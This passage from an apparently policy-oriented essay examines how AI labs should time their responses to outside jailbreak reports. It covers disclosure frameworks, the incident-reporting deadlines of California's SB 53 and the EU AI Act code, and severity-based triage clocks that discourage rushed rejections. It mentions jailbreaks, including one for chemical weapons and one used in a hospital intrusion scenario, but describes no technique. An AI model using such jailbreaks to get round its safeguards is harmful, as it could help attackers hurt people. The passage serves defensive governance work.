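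An outsider's jailbreak report doesn't qualify for this process. But a lab that can tell the public about its models' misbehaviour in 12 business days can presumably tell a reporter within a similar time whether it believes the report. The framework also shows that a deadline's effect depends on when the clock starts. The earliest of the six incidents OpenAI published in September 2026 happened in October 2025. The company may not have noticed it until much later, but the six-day limit starts only once a case is ready for disclosure, so it doesn't limit the time before that.

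### Legal deadlines for serious incidents

The law also sets deadlines, but they are for reporting incidents to public authorities. Labs must report these incidents even if no outsider has complained, and the rules don't entitle the person who found a jailbreak to a reply.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires major AI companies to publish and follow plans for preventing catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage (Fortune, 2026). The enacted law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. These include harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and death or injury caused by a developer losing control of a model.

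The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Act's voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* gives deadlines of five and 15 days from when the company becomes aware of the incident. The code, as published in July 2025, also sets two other deadlines.

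| Rule | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| EU code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU code | Death | 10 days |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

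A jailbreak report on its own will rarely trigger any of these legal deadlines. The invented researcher obtained attack code but didn't use it on anyone, so there is no incident to report. Even Barton-Cooper's chemical weapon jailbreak probably wouldn't have counted unless somebody had used it, though it described the kind of danger these laws are meant to prevent. If someone used a jailbroken model to help kill ten people, the attack might fall below California's threshold for catastrophe, but the lab would have to report it under the EU code.

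But a jailbreak report can lead staff to an incident. Suppose they search the logs for the researcher's technique and find that someone else used it three weeks ago to break into a hospital's computers. A legal deadline may start at that moment, and the shortest is 24 hours, so triage staff need to know whom to call in the legal team before they start searching. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sensibly covers detection, triage and external reporting of critical safety incidents in a single section. It is less clear whether a company is "aware" of an incident described in an unopened email, but a lab would be unwise to assume that it isn't.

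SB 53 could also turn some voluntary promises into duties, because large developers must follow the safety plans they publish. If a lab's plan set a 24-hour deadline for decisions on catastrophic jailbreaks, missing it could be a violation. That risk would make the promise more credible, but it also gives labs a reason to leave deadlines out of their plans.

### One deadline or several

The simplest rule would be a single deadline, such as a decision on every report within five business days. Reporters would know what to expect, and outsiders could check whether the lab complied. But the deadline would give staff a reason to close difficult reports too early.

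Suppose a lab gets 100 reports, and 90 of them take one day each to decide. The other ten describe jailbreaks that work only occasionally, and each takes 20 days to test properly. If staff finish those tests, the average decision takes 2.9 days and ten reports miss the deadline. If they close those ten as unreproducible on day five, the average falls to 1.4 days and every report meets the deadline. But if four of the ten were real, the lab has improved its response times by missing four jailbreaks.

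A deadline for mitigation similarly encourages staff to ship a crude classifier, so a lab should set one date for a temporary measure and a later one for refining it. The temporary measure needn't affect every user, since staff could begin by watching for the technique and suspending the accounts that use it.

Response deadlines based on severity make more sense because a week's delay does far more harm for some jailbreaks than for others. But nobody knows the severity when a report arrives. As with a priority lane, the lab has to base the initial deadline on a quick check of the reporter's claim, and it should change the deadline if testing shows that the claim was wrong.

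Here is one possible set of clocks, all starting when the report arrives:

| Claimed severity | Reply from a person | First decision | First mitigation, if the jailbreak is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers are causing grave harm with it, or its output could contribute to mass deaths | Within hours | 1 day | The same day |
| Serious help with hacking | 1 business day | 5 business days | 3 weeks |
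| Anything less | 3 business days | 30 days | With the next batch of fixes |

The exact numbers are judgement calls. The three weeks are based on how long Anthropic took for Fable 5 under pressure, so a lab with many such reports might need longer. Running the prompt 300 times is unlikely to be the main delay, because software can do that in hours. Finding an expert to grade the answers could take days, so a lab that promises a one-day decision on jailbreak reports involving biological weapons needs a biologist on call.

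The first decision can be provisional. If a prompt reported to produce weapons instructions gets 100 refusals in testing, staff can tell the reporter that they haven't reproduced the jailbreak, are treating it as possibly real, and will write again on a stated date. This is more useful to the reporter than a quick rejection, and it lets staff meet the deadline honestly.

Staff could use provisional decisions to postpone everything, so the lab should limit how often they can extend one without a manager's approval. A report that runs out of time should go to a more senior reviewer and never close automatically, the way old Firefox reports did when no second user had confirmed the bug.

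A lab can also discourage staff from closing reports too quickly by changing what it measures. Staff will learn to close difficult reports if managers see only the share of decisions made on time, so managers could also track how many closed reports a second reviewer later found to be real. Rushed rejections would then count against the team. The lab could publish both figures for each severity level, alongside the age of its oldest undecided report.
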